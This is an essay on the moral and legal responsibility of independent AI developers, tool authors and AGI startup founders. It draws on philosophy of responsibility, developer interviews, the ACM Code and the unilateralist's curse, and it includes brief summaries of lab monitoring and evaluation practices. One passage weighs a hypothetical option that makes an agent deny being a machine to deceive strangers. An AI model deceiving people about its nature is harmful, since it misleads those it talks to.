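# The responsibility of independent developers and startup founders for AI ethics and safety

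## Who builds AI outside the large labs, and what responsibility means

Independent AI developers are the engineers, open-source programmers and startup founders who build AI systems outside the large labs. The large labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models and have hundreds or thousands of staff. Independent developers' responsibility to other people for the systems they build is partly ethical and partly legal. It covers what they should do before anything goes wrong (test, warn, perhaps hold something back) and whether others may blame or sue them afterwards. Most independent developers make modest products, but a few want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), including the game programmer John Carmack, who founded Keen Technologies. AGI usually means AI that can do any cognitive task at least about as well as a human, though usage varies.

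Independent AI developers are a more varied group than the word "startup" suggests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) opens with a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It then describes East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal, and a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released all of it. "None of them asked permission," writes Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, who means it as praise. Mozilla advocates open software and picked favorable examples, but they are still a good reason not to treat every small builder as a hazard. People do worry, though, that developers of less benign projects also have no one to ask for permission.

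### Three builders and the checks they lack

Three imaginary people cover most of the ground.

The engineer is one of twelve employees at a company that sells software to clinics. She builds an AI agent, a program that uses a model to take actions with little supervision, such as sending messages or running commands. She decides what the agent may do, what it logs and which tests it must pass, within the time her manager allows. She did not train the underlying model, and she doesn't decide the launch date or the sales pitch. She knows her own product well, including its logs, the complaints about it and the odd things that patients type into it. Her knowledge of the model is roughly limited to what its maker has published.

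The tool author maintains a popular open-source library for building agents, mostly in the evenings. Before each release, he has nearly complete control because he chooses the design, the defaults, the documentation and whether to publish. Afterwards, he can release patches and warn users, but he cannot recall copies they have already downloaded. He hears from users mainly when they complain, so he may know a lot about a crash in one function without knowing that a clinic or a fraud ring depends on the library.

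The founder is raising money to build AGI with a small team. Early on, the founder has more control than either of the others over the direction of research, hiring, what investors hear, and even limits in the company's charter. The founder usually gives up some of that control with each round of funding. The engineer can test her agent on last month's messages, but the founder can know little about how the AGI system will behave because it does not exist yet.

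People in similar jobs at a large lab work under several kinds of checks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes sealed-off computing environments for models during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use them, protections against misuse once the public uses them, and a process for handling and disclosing incidents. Two months earlier, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", referring to the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. Anthropic also uses outside evaluators. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests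 the most capable models, were starting to receive much the same access as Anthropic's own employees, and that it also works with SecureBio and Accenture.

A company of twelve normally has no review board, no security team and nobody whose job is to reject unsafe plans. Some of these gaps are harmless, because a booking agent for clinics does not need the containment that a frontier training run does. If the engineer rents a model through a lab's service, she also gets the lab's filters and monitoring. If she uses an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, she benefits from whatever testing its maker did but has to do the monitoring herself. The tool author has a check that most lab products lack, because outsiders can read his code.

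The large labs' checks are also weaker than a list of them suggests. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely and tell readers that material had been redacted. This is a limited check, but much more than a small company usually has.

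Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it for money. In a young startup, the people who examine the founder's plans most closely are typically investors and early employees, most of whom own shares and so don't meet this standard.

### Cheap capability, and who can get it

The missing checks matter more because small builders can produce more than weak systems. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of work for the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Just under eighteen months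 later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fall fastest soon after a level of performance first appears, by 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), measures the trend from 2023. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what people pay in the market, so the figures are approximate.

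These are prices for using a model, and they help the engineer and the tool author's users far more than they help the founder. A company that wants to invent a new kind of system has to pay for research, which takes much of the money. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) used media reports to estimate that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users.

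In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, a reader called Mira pointed out that finished work needs retries, verification and human sign-off. Mira expected the price of these to fall much more slowly than the price of reaching a given benchmark score, but gave no figures. If Mira is right, that is a problem for small firms, because the capability they can afford will grow much faster than their ability to pay for checking it.

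Good models also become available outside the large labs within months. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, identified the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap has been short for years. Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days when its weights came out, and DeepSeek-R1 by 130. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the true frontier is probably longer. Mozilla estimated the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

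An individual may not be able to run the largest of these models at home, but smaller ones later reach similar capabilities. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. It inferred that new frontier capabilities would probably be widely available, without restrictions, in under a year. As a rule of thumb, then, a competent person outside the labs can run models with the capabilities that worried a lab's safety team a year earlier.

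### Four senses of "responsible"

Saying that the tool author "is responsible" for an accident can mean several things, and arguments about AI often shift between them. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in distinguishing four senses of the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O".

Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. An actor has it by being a cause of the outcome, even a minor one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. By this test, a dropped match and dry hay are both causes of the fire that follows.

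Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. These should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. A manager who tells an engineer to deliver on time, when that means delivering something unsafe, has given her conflicting duties.

Legal liability means that a person or company can be punished or made to pay compensation. Negligence is the main basis for civil claims in common-law countries such as England and the United States. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty.

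Moral responsibility has a weaker form, attributability, and a stronger form, accountability. An outcome is attributable to a person who caused it by a voluntary act and could reasonably have foreseen it, and it is then fair to ask for that person's reasons. A person is accountable for an outcome if it is attributable to them and they failed to meet a moral duty or the ordinary standard of care for others. Others may then rightly resent and blame them.

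Two of these conditions appear in almost every discussion of blame. The control condition is that the person could in practice have chosen otherwise. The knowledge condition is that the person did not act in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. Ignorance is therefore an excuse only when it was itself reasonable. A developer can be blamed for recklessness, which is seeing an unjustified risk and going ahead anyway, or for negligence, which is missing such a risk when a little thought would have revealed it.

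In this scheme, liability and moral responsibility both require causation, but causation alone is never enough for either. AI systems can be causes and can have tasks, but Porter and colleagues exclude them from liability and blame because they cannot choose to act differently. Most philosophers also exclude them, though some give other reasons, such as a lack of consciousness or understanding. So "the model did it" may be true as a statement about causes, but it doesn't excuse anyone.

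Blame and liability are backward-looking because they concern something that has already happened. A duty to make something happen or prevent it is forward-looking and has looser requirements. A person who has the skill to prevent a harm and is well placed to do so can have a duty to act without being at fault or having helped create the danger.

One part of this framework, role-responsibility, is hard to apply to independent developers because it assumes that somebody has assigned the roles. A large lab assigns them through job descriptions and through its safety framework, a published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Nobody assigned the tool author a role, and the founder defines their own. Where an organisation has failed to assign the right duties, Porter and colleagues fall back on the care and respect that people generally expect of one another.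 For someone who works alone, that general expectation has to define most of their duties, and it is much vaguer than a job description.

### A missed message at a dental clinic

Suppose the engineer built an agent with the tool author's library to answer messages for a dental clinic. Two days after an extraction, a patient writes to ask about her follow-up visit and mentions that her jaw is swollen and swallowing hurts. The agent treats this as a booking request, offers a slot eight days away and marks the message as done, because the library does so by default once any action succeeds. A receptionist is supposed to skim the finished messages, among other duties, but there are four hundred that day and she misses this one. The patient ends up in intensive care with a spreading infection.

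Nearly everyone in the story is causally responsible. The agent misread the message, the engineer let it close conversations without a human, the tool author chose the default, and the receptionist overlooked the result. If any one of these had gone differently, someone would probably have phoned the patient. Causation therefore does little to identify who should be held responsible. This is part of the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for a harm to which many contributed.

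Roles narrow the question of responsibility further. The agent had only a task. The receptionist had a duty to check, but nobody can read four hundred messages carefully between phone calls, so her role fails the achievability condition. She is still the person most likely to be blamed, because she is the last human in the chain. Porter and colleagues use a borrowed term for this position, the "moral crumple zone", and give a real case of its legal counterpart. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Investigators documented serious engineering failures, but only the safety driver, who had been negligent and pleaded guilty, was held criminally liable.

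The patient's lawyer would probably pursue the clinic and the software company first, since an employer can be liable for an employee's negligence. If the receptionist had caught the message in time, the patient would not have been injured and would have had no negligence claim, but the engineer's design would have been just as careless. Legal liability therefore depends partly on luck, but the duty to design carefully applies whether or not anyone is hurt.

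Whether the engineer deserves moral blame depends on control and knowledge. She could have routed every message that mentioned a symptom to a human, and she could easily have foreseen that dental patients would write about pain, so she was negligent. If her test logs had already shown two such messages being misrouted and she shipped the agent anyway, she was reckless, which is worse. If she had reported the logs and her manager overruled her, much of the blame, though perhaps not all, moves to the manager.

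The tool author is further from the harm and could not have known about this clinic. But if a user had told him six months earlier that the default was hiding unanswered messages, he would have known about the problem and could easily have fixed it, so "I only wrote the library" would be a weak reply.

Forward-looking duties arise as soon as the facts come out, and some fall on people who did nothing wrong. The engineer should change the rule and search the other clinics' finished messages for similar cases, and the company should tell those clinics. Even if no one had warned the tool author, he now knows what the default can do and should change it or add a prominent warning.

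There has been no accident of this kind by which to judge the founder. Others can already hold the founder to account for past acts, such as a misleading claim to investors, but the harms people fear from AGI lie in the future. Nearly all of the founder's responsibility for those harms is therefore forward-looking and has to rest on estimates that informed people dispute.

### Ethics and safety

The common phrase "AI ethics and safety" suggests a narrow sense of ethics, which is treating people fairly and decently, and perhaps AI systems too, if any of them have interests of their own. Safety means preventing serious harm. Philosophers use "ethics" in a broader sense that includes safety, because injuring people through carelessness is wrong. The narrow sense is still useful because a system can fail at one without failing at the other.

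The dental agent could fail at both ethics and safety, and fixing one failure might not fix the other. Suppose it gave later appointments to patients who wrote in halting English. That would be unfair even if nobody ended up in hospital, and the engineer would find the fault by comparing how the agent treats different groups. The missed infection is a safety failure, and it would still be one if the agent overlooked symptoms equally across all groups. To find that fault, she would have to look for rare messages with serious consequences, because an average over thousands of ordinary bookings would hide them.

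The balance between ethics and safety also differs from one builder to another. The engineer faces questions of fairness, consent and honesty every week, and a danger to life only occasionally. For someone who intends to build AGI, the safety stakes are far larger, because a system that matched people at every cognitive task could do far more damage than a booking agent. Developers do not always give the two equal weight. One founder may treat customers and staff scrupulously but think talk of catastrophe is premature. Another may worry about catastrophe but never ask whose work went into the training data. A journalist who reports either founder's opinion on one subject as an opinion on both will misrepresent that founder.

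## How much responsibility one engineer bears

Several people contributed to the missed message at the dental clinic, yet none of them did anything that seems serious enough to put a patient in intensive care. The political theorist Dennis Thompson found the same difficulty among government officials and named it the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) proposed judging each official by two criteria, whether they helped cause the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and by choice. Officials may contest the first by denying that their part made any difference, and the second by saying that they didn't know or had no choice.

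Two simpler solutions are to blame whoever is in charge or to blame the organisation as a whole. Thompson (2014) rejects both in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, pointing out that a political leader who publicly "takes responsibility" tends to suffer little for it, and that the gesture often ends the search for anyone else at fault. If only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did.

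It is easier to identify who is responsible for a harm when the harm is described precisely. It is hard to name anyone who caused all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but investigators may well be able to name the people who skipped the usual precautions in drilling the well. Likewise, it is fairly easy to find out who turned off an alert, but hopeless to look for whoever is responsible for "AI harming patients". Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think Thompson reached his pessimistic conclusion too quickly. For a small team they are probably right, because someone can usually reconstruct who decided what, although it is harder to say how much blame each decision deserves.

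### Why blame does not come in shares

Suppose five colleagues build an agent that renews repeat prescriptions for a chain of clinics. One lets the agent copy the previous dose without checking recent blood tests. Another leaves patients with kidney disease out of the test data because their records are messy. A third decides that no pharmacist needs to check renewals, a fourth designs a staff screen that shows each drug but not the dose, and the fifth turns off the alert for unusual doses because it keeps going off. Within a month, forty patients whose kidneys have worsened are in hospital with too much of a drug in their blood. No single choice would have hurt anyone by itself, because the other safeguards would have caught the error. Any one of the five could have prevented the harm by choosing differently.

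Dividing the forty patients among the five colleagues, so that each is responsible for eight, follows what Derek Parfit called the "share of the total" view. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he considered this view a plain mistake. In one of his counterexamples, which Philosophy Now retells, a hundred people will die unless I and three others all join a mission to save them, but I could instead save fifty people elsewhere on my own. My share of the hundred is twenty-five, so on the share view I should save the fifty. The hundred then die, and fifty more people are dead than if I had joined. The view can also give the wrong answer when the rescuers can manage without me and I could save ten people elsewhere. My share of the hundred still exceeds ten, so on the share view I should join the mission even though it doesn't need me.

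The colleague who turned off the alert could make the same mistake. Suppose he has one free day before the launch, and he can either restore the alert or fix a fault in another product that will injure ten people. If he counts only his share of each result, he will credit himself with protecting eight patients by restoring the alert and ten people by fixing the fault, so he will fix the fault. But restoring the alert would protect forty patients, so he ought to do that.

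But if each of the five is responsible for forty injuries, the total is two hundred, and there were only forty. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a blog post about the share view, answers this with the example of a debate won by two votes to one. The winner and each of the two judges who voted for the winner made the whole difference to the result, but there was still only one victory. Each person's figure of forty measures what would have changed if that person had acted differently, so the five figures need not add up to the size of the harm.

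Counting differences has a weakness of its own. Suppose two of the colleagues had each written a faulty rule, and either rule was enough to produce the wrong doses. Each could then truthfully claim that the same forty patients would have ended up in hospital without his mistake. Parfit's answer is to look at what the two did together. Had both acted differently, nobody would have come to harm, so both acted wrongly. (The claim that some stranger would have built the system anyway, known as the replaceability argument, raises further problems and matters most for people who found AGI companies.)

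Parfit's rescue cases are about what people ought to do, which doesn't settle how much to blame them afterwards. The five colleagues all made the same difference, but they are not equally culpable. If the one who turned off the alert had seen that it was going off for kidney patients, he was reckless. The designer of the screen may have had good reason to expect a pharmacist to check every dose, in which case she deserves little blame. Each person's blame depends on what they knew and controlled, and blaming one person more doesn't mean blaming the others less. I suspect the idea of dividing responsibility into shares comes from compensation, which must be divided so that the forty patients don't collect their losses five times over.

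This does not fully solve Thompson's problem. He accepts that in the largest disasters the harm exceeds the sum of individual faults, even after each person has taken the blame they deserve. He therefore turns from past outcomes to the design of the organisation. He argues that investigators should establish who did what, separate personal errors from structural defects, and name particular people to oversee the structure in future. He criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to judge individuals. Its report stated that information "was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it, so nobody could tell which jobs to redesign.

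Many software teams hold "blameless" reviews after an accident, hoping people will admit mistakes more freely. This practice is compatible with Thompson's view as long as the reviews record who decided what. The five colleagues might conclude that one of them should approve every change to a safety alert and have the power to delay a launch.

### When the team is one person

The tool author has no colleagues to blame. Nobody ordered him to choose the default that hid the dental patient's message, and no manager withheld information from him.

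The engineer still shares responsibility with people outside his project. A lab trained the model, the engineer built the agent and the clinic decided how many messages a receptionist should check. Within a company, a manager can settle who is responsible for what. Strangers who build on each other's work usually have only the documentation and the licence to go by, and they may not read either. The tool author may assume that anyone who uses his library in a clinic will test the defaults, while the engineer assumes that a popular library has safe ones. Both assumptions are understandable, but together they leave the defaults untested.

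Thompson's remedy is also harder to apply, because someone who works alone can't be his own independent overseer. He can partly make up for this by sharing control of releases with a second maintainer, or by giving users a place to report dangers and reading their reports.

In a startup's first months, one or two founders decide who may halt a release, who reviews the tests and whether an employee's objection can reach the board. Responsibility is therefore easier to assign than in the organisations Thompson describes, whose design often results from many decisions by many people over a long period, which makes it hard to blame anyone for its defects. A founder who wrote none of the code that caused an accident may still be the person most responsible for the fact that nobody was in a position to stop it. Founders create the problem of many hands as they hire, but for a while they are unusually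 able to limit it.

### Four excuses

Developers have their own versions of the officials' excuses. Griffin, Green and Welie (2025) argue in *Excuses, excuses* that the AI industry depends on its developers but unjustifiably marginalises them as moral agents. They draw on two philosophers to work out what makes a good developer.

Arthur Isak Applbaum writes about adversary roles, such as that of a defence lawyer who tries to make a truthful witness look unreliable. The lawyer will reply that this is the job, and that the system is fair because a prosecutor pushes just as hard the other way. Applbaum doubts that a role can by itself permit what would otherwise be wrong. The role must be justifiable to the people it harms. An engineer who says she only builds what the client specifies has a weaker defence than the lawyer, because no opposing engineer has the job of protecting the people her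 work could harm.

The article takes three conditions for moral agency from the other philosopher, Alasdair MacIntyre, according to Devdiscourse's news summary, *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame*. Developers must see themselves as more than their role, have a community with which they can discuss their choices, and work somewhere that lets them act on their conclusions. The article compares these conditions with the results of 12 earlier studies and finds that developers do feel responsible for more than their role, but lack a strong community and often work in places that discourage them from acting. Solo developers have more freedom to act than most employees, but they may have even fewer people to discuss their choices with, since strangers who review their code will usually look for bugs.

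Devdiscourse lists four excuses that the article rejects: intentionality, ignorance, compulsion and inevitability. Intentionality, the claim that developers answer only for the uses they intended, fails when they can foresee other uses, as the dental engineer could. Intentions still affect blame, so someone who sells software to stalkers deserves harsher judgment than someone whose library a stalker happens to use.

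The inevitability excuse is that harms such as bias or lost jobs come with progress. The paper argues that if a harm is inevitable, there is all the more reason to reduce it. I think this is right, because the excuse confuses the claim that some harm will happen with the claim that its extent is fixed. Every agent will probably misread some messages, but how many it misreads, and whether a human notices, depend on people's choices. The excuse would hold if nobody could reduce the harm, but it is hard to think of a product for which that is true.

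A better excuse, which developers often give, is that they can't predict how other people will use a system. The paper argues that those who select and refine the data are in the best position to anticipate misuse. That is a fair reply to someone who trains a model, but less fair to an engineer who rents one and has never seen its training data.

*Mele's Digital Zygote*, a 2025 article on responsibility for neural networks, describes another, deeper problem, which is that some features of these networks seem to make their decisions unforeseeable. That would weaken the usual argument for blaming developers, which is that they control a network's design and training and so are negligent if they fail to prevent a foreseeable bad decision.

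Thompson's work on officials suggests that an executive can be responsible for a subordinate's lapse without having foreseen that particular lapse, because some kinds of fault are so common that any competent person would expect them and take precautions. Likewise, the engineer couldn't know which message her agent would misread, but she could be nearly certain that it would misread some. By the same reasoning, ignorance excuses her only for kinds of failure that nobody had reason to expect.

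Compulsion can also be an excuse in some cases. Developers often feel that their employer has left them no choice, and the pressure is real, but according to the paper they usually keep some discretion over details such as model settings and performance thresholds. When they have none, the threat of losing their job is a reason to blame them less, and how much less depends on what was at stake. Most people would forgive an engineer who shipped an irritating product to keep her salary, but few would forgive her for hiding a lethal fault. The tool author can't use this excuse. Founders sometimes cite pressure from investors, but they chose to take the investors' money.

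### Power over deployment

The strongest reply to *Excuses, excuses* is that developers are moral agents but have too little power for this to matter much. The engineer doesn't set the launch date, choose the customers or hire the receptionists. She can show her manager the logs, but if he launches anyway, she has only bad options left.

Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, an interview with Tricia Griffin, describes three options for a developer asked to do something unethical. She can quit, resort to "malicious compliance" (deliberately doing a bad job or pretending the request isn't feasible), or become a whistleblower. Whistleblowing often ends a career, though the law protects some people who report dangers. Griffin also concedes that developers have little political power as a group. They already have excellent pay and conditions, so they see little need for unions, and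 companies can look for other people who will do the work.

The New Atlantis' *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics* replies to an essay by Dominic Burbidge. It agrees with him that AI ethics must begin with the people who write the algorithms, but denies that it would be enough for them to know good moral theory.

Griffin's interviews give a rough idea of how much power developers have. Between February and October 2022, she interviewed 40 developers from various countries and industries, 30 of whom she found through LinkedIn and the rest through referrals. She asked 37 of them whether they could pause a project, or pull part of a product out of use, while someone investigated a possible harm. Seventeen said they could, 13 said they could only take the matter to a manager, and seven said they lacked the authority. When she asked whether developers in their position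 should have this power, 16 said yes and 18 said they should only be able to raise the issue with someone senior.

Thirty of the 37 people who answered could therefore stop the work or escalate the problem, which is more power than the objection implies. I treat this as an upper estimate, because people who agree to discuss the ethics of their job are probably not typical, and nobody checked whether their managers would have agreed with them. The interviewees also told Griffin that their authority shrinks once a system is in use, which is when many harms are discovered. The interviews ended just before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they describe an industry under less commercial pressure.

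The interviews are more convincing as evidence that developers overlook some of their own power. Many participants described algorithms as neutral tools, and one data scientist insisted that an algorithm can't be fair or unfair. Yet the same person listed decisions that developers make, often on their own: which data to collect, what to throw away, which model to use, what it should optimise and sometimes what the product does. Another participant described choosing a balance between a measure of safety and a measure of fairness. That is an ethical decision about other people's lives, even if the developer sees it as a technical one.

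The objection therefore holds for deployment but not for design. Even if the engineer argued against the launch and lost, she has to answer for the rule that let the agent close conversations, because she wrote it. Griffin similarly wants legal responsibility to lie with the companies that deploy a system, or their chief executives, and expects developers to explain their choices. In Porter and colleagues' terms, this is closer to attributability than to full accountability.

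Griffin's example is the Dutch child-benefit scandal, in which an algorithm treated single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as more likely to commit fraud. Someone set those parameters, she says, but the public discussion never included the developers. Even if none of them deserved punishment, they could have explained who had asked for what.

An engineer in a company of twelve probably has more influence than one in a large lab, because she can talk directly to the person who decides. She also has fewer people to turn to if that person refuses to listen.

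### What developers believe about their own responsibility

People in small, hurried teams have tended to define their responsibility narrowly. *This is Just a Prototype*, a 2020 study of startup-like settings, found that developers felt most responsible for fixing bugs and meeting project goals. Later in the interviews they raised ethical worries, but they considered them irrelevant to their current work. That attitude is understandable for a prototype, but a startup's prototype can become its product without anyone setting aside time to reconsider.

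But engineers can hesitate without evading responsibility. Vaast (2025), in *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, interviewed 55 AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. She treats ambivalence as part of the job, because there are often reasonable arguments for opposite courses of action. The dental engineer faces a mild version of this. If she sends every doubtful message to the receptionist, the receptionist may miss the urgent ones.

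Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *‘It wasn’t me’*, tested whether programmers' sense of responsibility affects what they intend to do. They recruited 263 programmers living in the United States through a paid survey site and randomly gave each one of two short texts. In one text, leading experts agreed that a programmer's main role is technical, that fairness is a matter for other people, and that autonomous systems will eventually bear responsibility themselves. In the other, the experts agreed that the role is both technical and ethical and that programmers share the responsibility for combating bias. Participants then rated nine statements about correcting bias, including a promise to speak up for minority groups facing discrimination, on a scale from 1 to 7.

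Those who read that they were responsible scored 5.36 on average, compared with 4.72 for the others. The difference came almost entirely from the half of the sample who were more comfortable with inequality between social groups, as measured by a standard questionnaire. They averaged 5.02 after the text that assigned responsibility and 3.71 after the text that denied it. In the other half, the averages were 5.70 and 5.61, which is not a clear difference.

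Román Almánzar and colleagues conclude that a stronger sense of responsibility increases the intention to correct bias, but their design doesn't quite show that. No participants read a neutral text, so one text may have raised the scores or the other may have lowered them. If the scores were lowered, the practical lesson would be that managers and industry figures should stop telling programmers that ethics is someone else's job. Several of the statements also resembled the text that participants had just read, and agreeing with them in a five-minute anonymous survey had no consequences for them. The experiment is decent evidence that what programmers hear about their role affects their attitudes, but it doesn't show whether this would make anyone delay a launch.

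### A code without a licence

Doctors have a professional code and can lose their licence for serious violations. The nearest equivalent for programmers is the Association for Computing Machinery's Code of Ethics, last revised in 2018. It requires members to avoid harm, to be honest about what a system can and can't do, and to evaluate its risks thoroughly, taking extraordinary care with machine learning. Members must also report signs of danger. If those in charge do nothing, it may be necessary to blow the whistle, but only after careful thought, because mistaken reports can also do harm.

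The Code's guidance is more specific than critics of ethics codes tend to admit. If the dental engineer's test logs showed two misrouted messages, the Code would require her to report them, and it also covers what she should consider if her manager dismissed the problem.

Enforcement is the Code's weak point. The ACM can expel a member who violates it, but an expelled programmer can keep working, because nobody needs a licence or ACM membership to build and sell most kinds of software. The tool author may never have thought of joining.

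Reading the Code doesn't seem to change decisions either. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software-engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that each required an ethical decision. They found no difference between the answers of participants told to take the ACM Code into account and those of the rest. A page of text did have an effect in the experiment by Román Almánzar and colleagues, but that experiment measured agreement with general statements, while this one asked what people would do in particular situations. I would give more weight to the scenarios for predicting how someone will behave at work, although they were also hypothetical.

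Even if a code doesn't change anyone's mind, it can strengthen an engineer's objection to a launch, because she can cite a published standard instead of relying only on her own opinion against her manager's. Standards could also help with the problem of foreseeability. *Mele's Digital Zygote* explains that if there were accepted standards for training and evaluating neural networks, a developer who ignored them would be blameworthy even if nobody could have predicted the result. The ACM Code is too general to serve as such a standard, since it doesn't specify, for example, how many messages about pain a dental agent may miss.

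### Refusing to do the work

When Griffin asked developers whom they admired, they named people such as Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about American surveillance, and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. They most valued the courage to risk a good position for a principle. Joseph Redmon, whom they didn't name, made a quieter choice and stopped doing computer vision research.

As a graduate student at the University of Washington, Redmon created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a system that finds and labels objects in an image in one pass through a neural network. It was fast enough for live video, and he published the code for anyone to use. His 2018 report on the third version, written with Ali Farhadi, ended with uneasy jokes about the military and others funding computer vision.

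In February 2020 he announced on Twitter that he had given up research in the field. He wrote that he had loved the work but could no longer ignore its military uses and the threat to privacy. The announcement was part of a discussion about a new rule at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which required authors to describe the wider effects of their research. He added that for most of graduate school he had believed that science was apolitical and research was good whatever its subject.

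Other developers continued YOLO without Redmon. In April 2020 Alexey Bochkovskiy and two colleagues published a fourth version, which they reported to be 10% more accurate and 12% faster than Redmon's last. A company called Ultralytics released a fifth in June. If Redmon aimed to slow the technology down, there is no sign that he succeeded. Other people already had the code, and many of them could improve it.

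That may not have been his aim. A person can reasonably decline to spend years on something he expects others to use for harm, even if they will manage without him. His statement also gave the argument over the NeurIPS rule an example of a successful researcher who had taken the question seriously enough to stop. But when people who worry about a field's effects leave it, the field loses them and those who stay decide what to build next. I doubt this loss was large in Redmon's case, because staying would have given him little control over a detector that anyone could download.

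Refusal can achieve more before a release, especially when several people refuse together. If all five colleagues on the prescription team had declined to launch without a pharmacist, the company could hardly have replaced them within the month. One person can also refuse only part of the job. The dental engineer could keep working on the agent but decline to let it close any conversation that mentions a symptom. In a company of twelve, finding someone else to write that rule would take time, and her manager might well find it easier to let a human read those messages.

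## Responsibility for releasing tools that others can misuse

Joseph Redmon's refusal came years after he had published YOLO. Unlike refusing a task, publishing code or model weights can't be undone, so developers have to think about how others might misuse them before release.

### Blaming the user

The simplest defence of releasing a tool is that whoever misuses it is at fault. Suppose the tool author adds a feature that lets an agent hold separate written conversations with thousands of people. A housing charity uses it to remind tenants about court dates, and a fraud ring uses it to pose as grandchildren in trouble. Both use the same code, but the fraudsters chose to lie and knew far more about their plans than the author did.

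This shows that the fraudsters are guilty, which nobody disputes. It clears the author only if one person's free and deliberate wrong removes responsibility from everyone who made it possible. Few people believe that in ordinary life. If a man announces that he is going to burn down his neighbour's house, a shopkeeper who then sells him petrol has done something wrong, even though only the man decides to light the match. As with the five colleagues on the prescription team, one person can be fully to blame while another is also to blame.

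The shopkeeper is to blame because he could foresee the fire. But blame can't extend to every foreseeable misuse, or nobody could release a communication tool without blame, since anyone who writes an email program can foresee that some people will use it to lie. Responsibility also depends on how specific and likely the misuse is, how much harm it would do, and how much the tool adds to what a wrongdoer could already do. The developer also has to consider how much a precaution would burden honest users.

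By these tests, the bulk-message feature is probably defensible. Schools and clinics have many uses for it, and a daily limit that users must deliberately raise would hardly bother them. An option that made the agent deny being a machine would be much harder to defend. It might have honest uses in games, but its obvious use is to deceive strangers. The developer can decide to publish the first feature and leave out the second without knowing who will download the tool.

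### The unilateralist's curse

A conscientious developer can ask all these questions and still get the answer wrong. The mistake then affects other people, and those who decided against the same release can't reverse it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations in which many people could each take an action alone, and each acts if they judge that it would benefit everyone. The most optimistic person's judgment then determines whether the action happens, so harmful actions happen too often.

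The arithmetic is simple. Suppose n people each hold a tool that nobody ought to release, and each has a probability p of wrongly concluding that release would be a good thing. One person holds back with probability 1 − p. If they judge independently, all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one releases the tool is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If ten people can each release a tool that should be withheld, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release it, the chance that at least one of them does is about 65%.

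Bostrom and colleagues derive p from a model in which each person's estimate of the release's value is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, one person will think the release worthwhile about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance of a release rises to about 50%, even though nobody in the model is greedy or biased. The average of their estimates would usually give the right answer, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate because any one of them can release the tool.

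Auctions have the same structure. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that the winner may have paid too much by every other bidder's estimate. Experienced bidders therefore offer less than they think an item is worth. A developer can make a similar correction by estimating the value of a release as if everyone else who could make it had decided not to. In one version of the model, if only one person could make the release, they should go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero. If two people could, each should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and if four could, only if it is above 1.

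Few people can do that calculation for a real tool, so Bostrom and colleagues also offer simpler rules. Developers could defer to existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote among those able to act, or imagine how such a vote would go. Developers may still disagree with the majority, as long as they don't act on their disagreement. A large group of biologists in the United States did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The Asilomar conference produced guidelines the following February.

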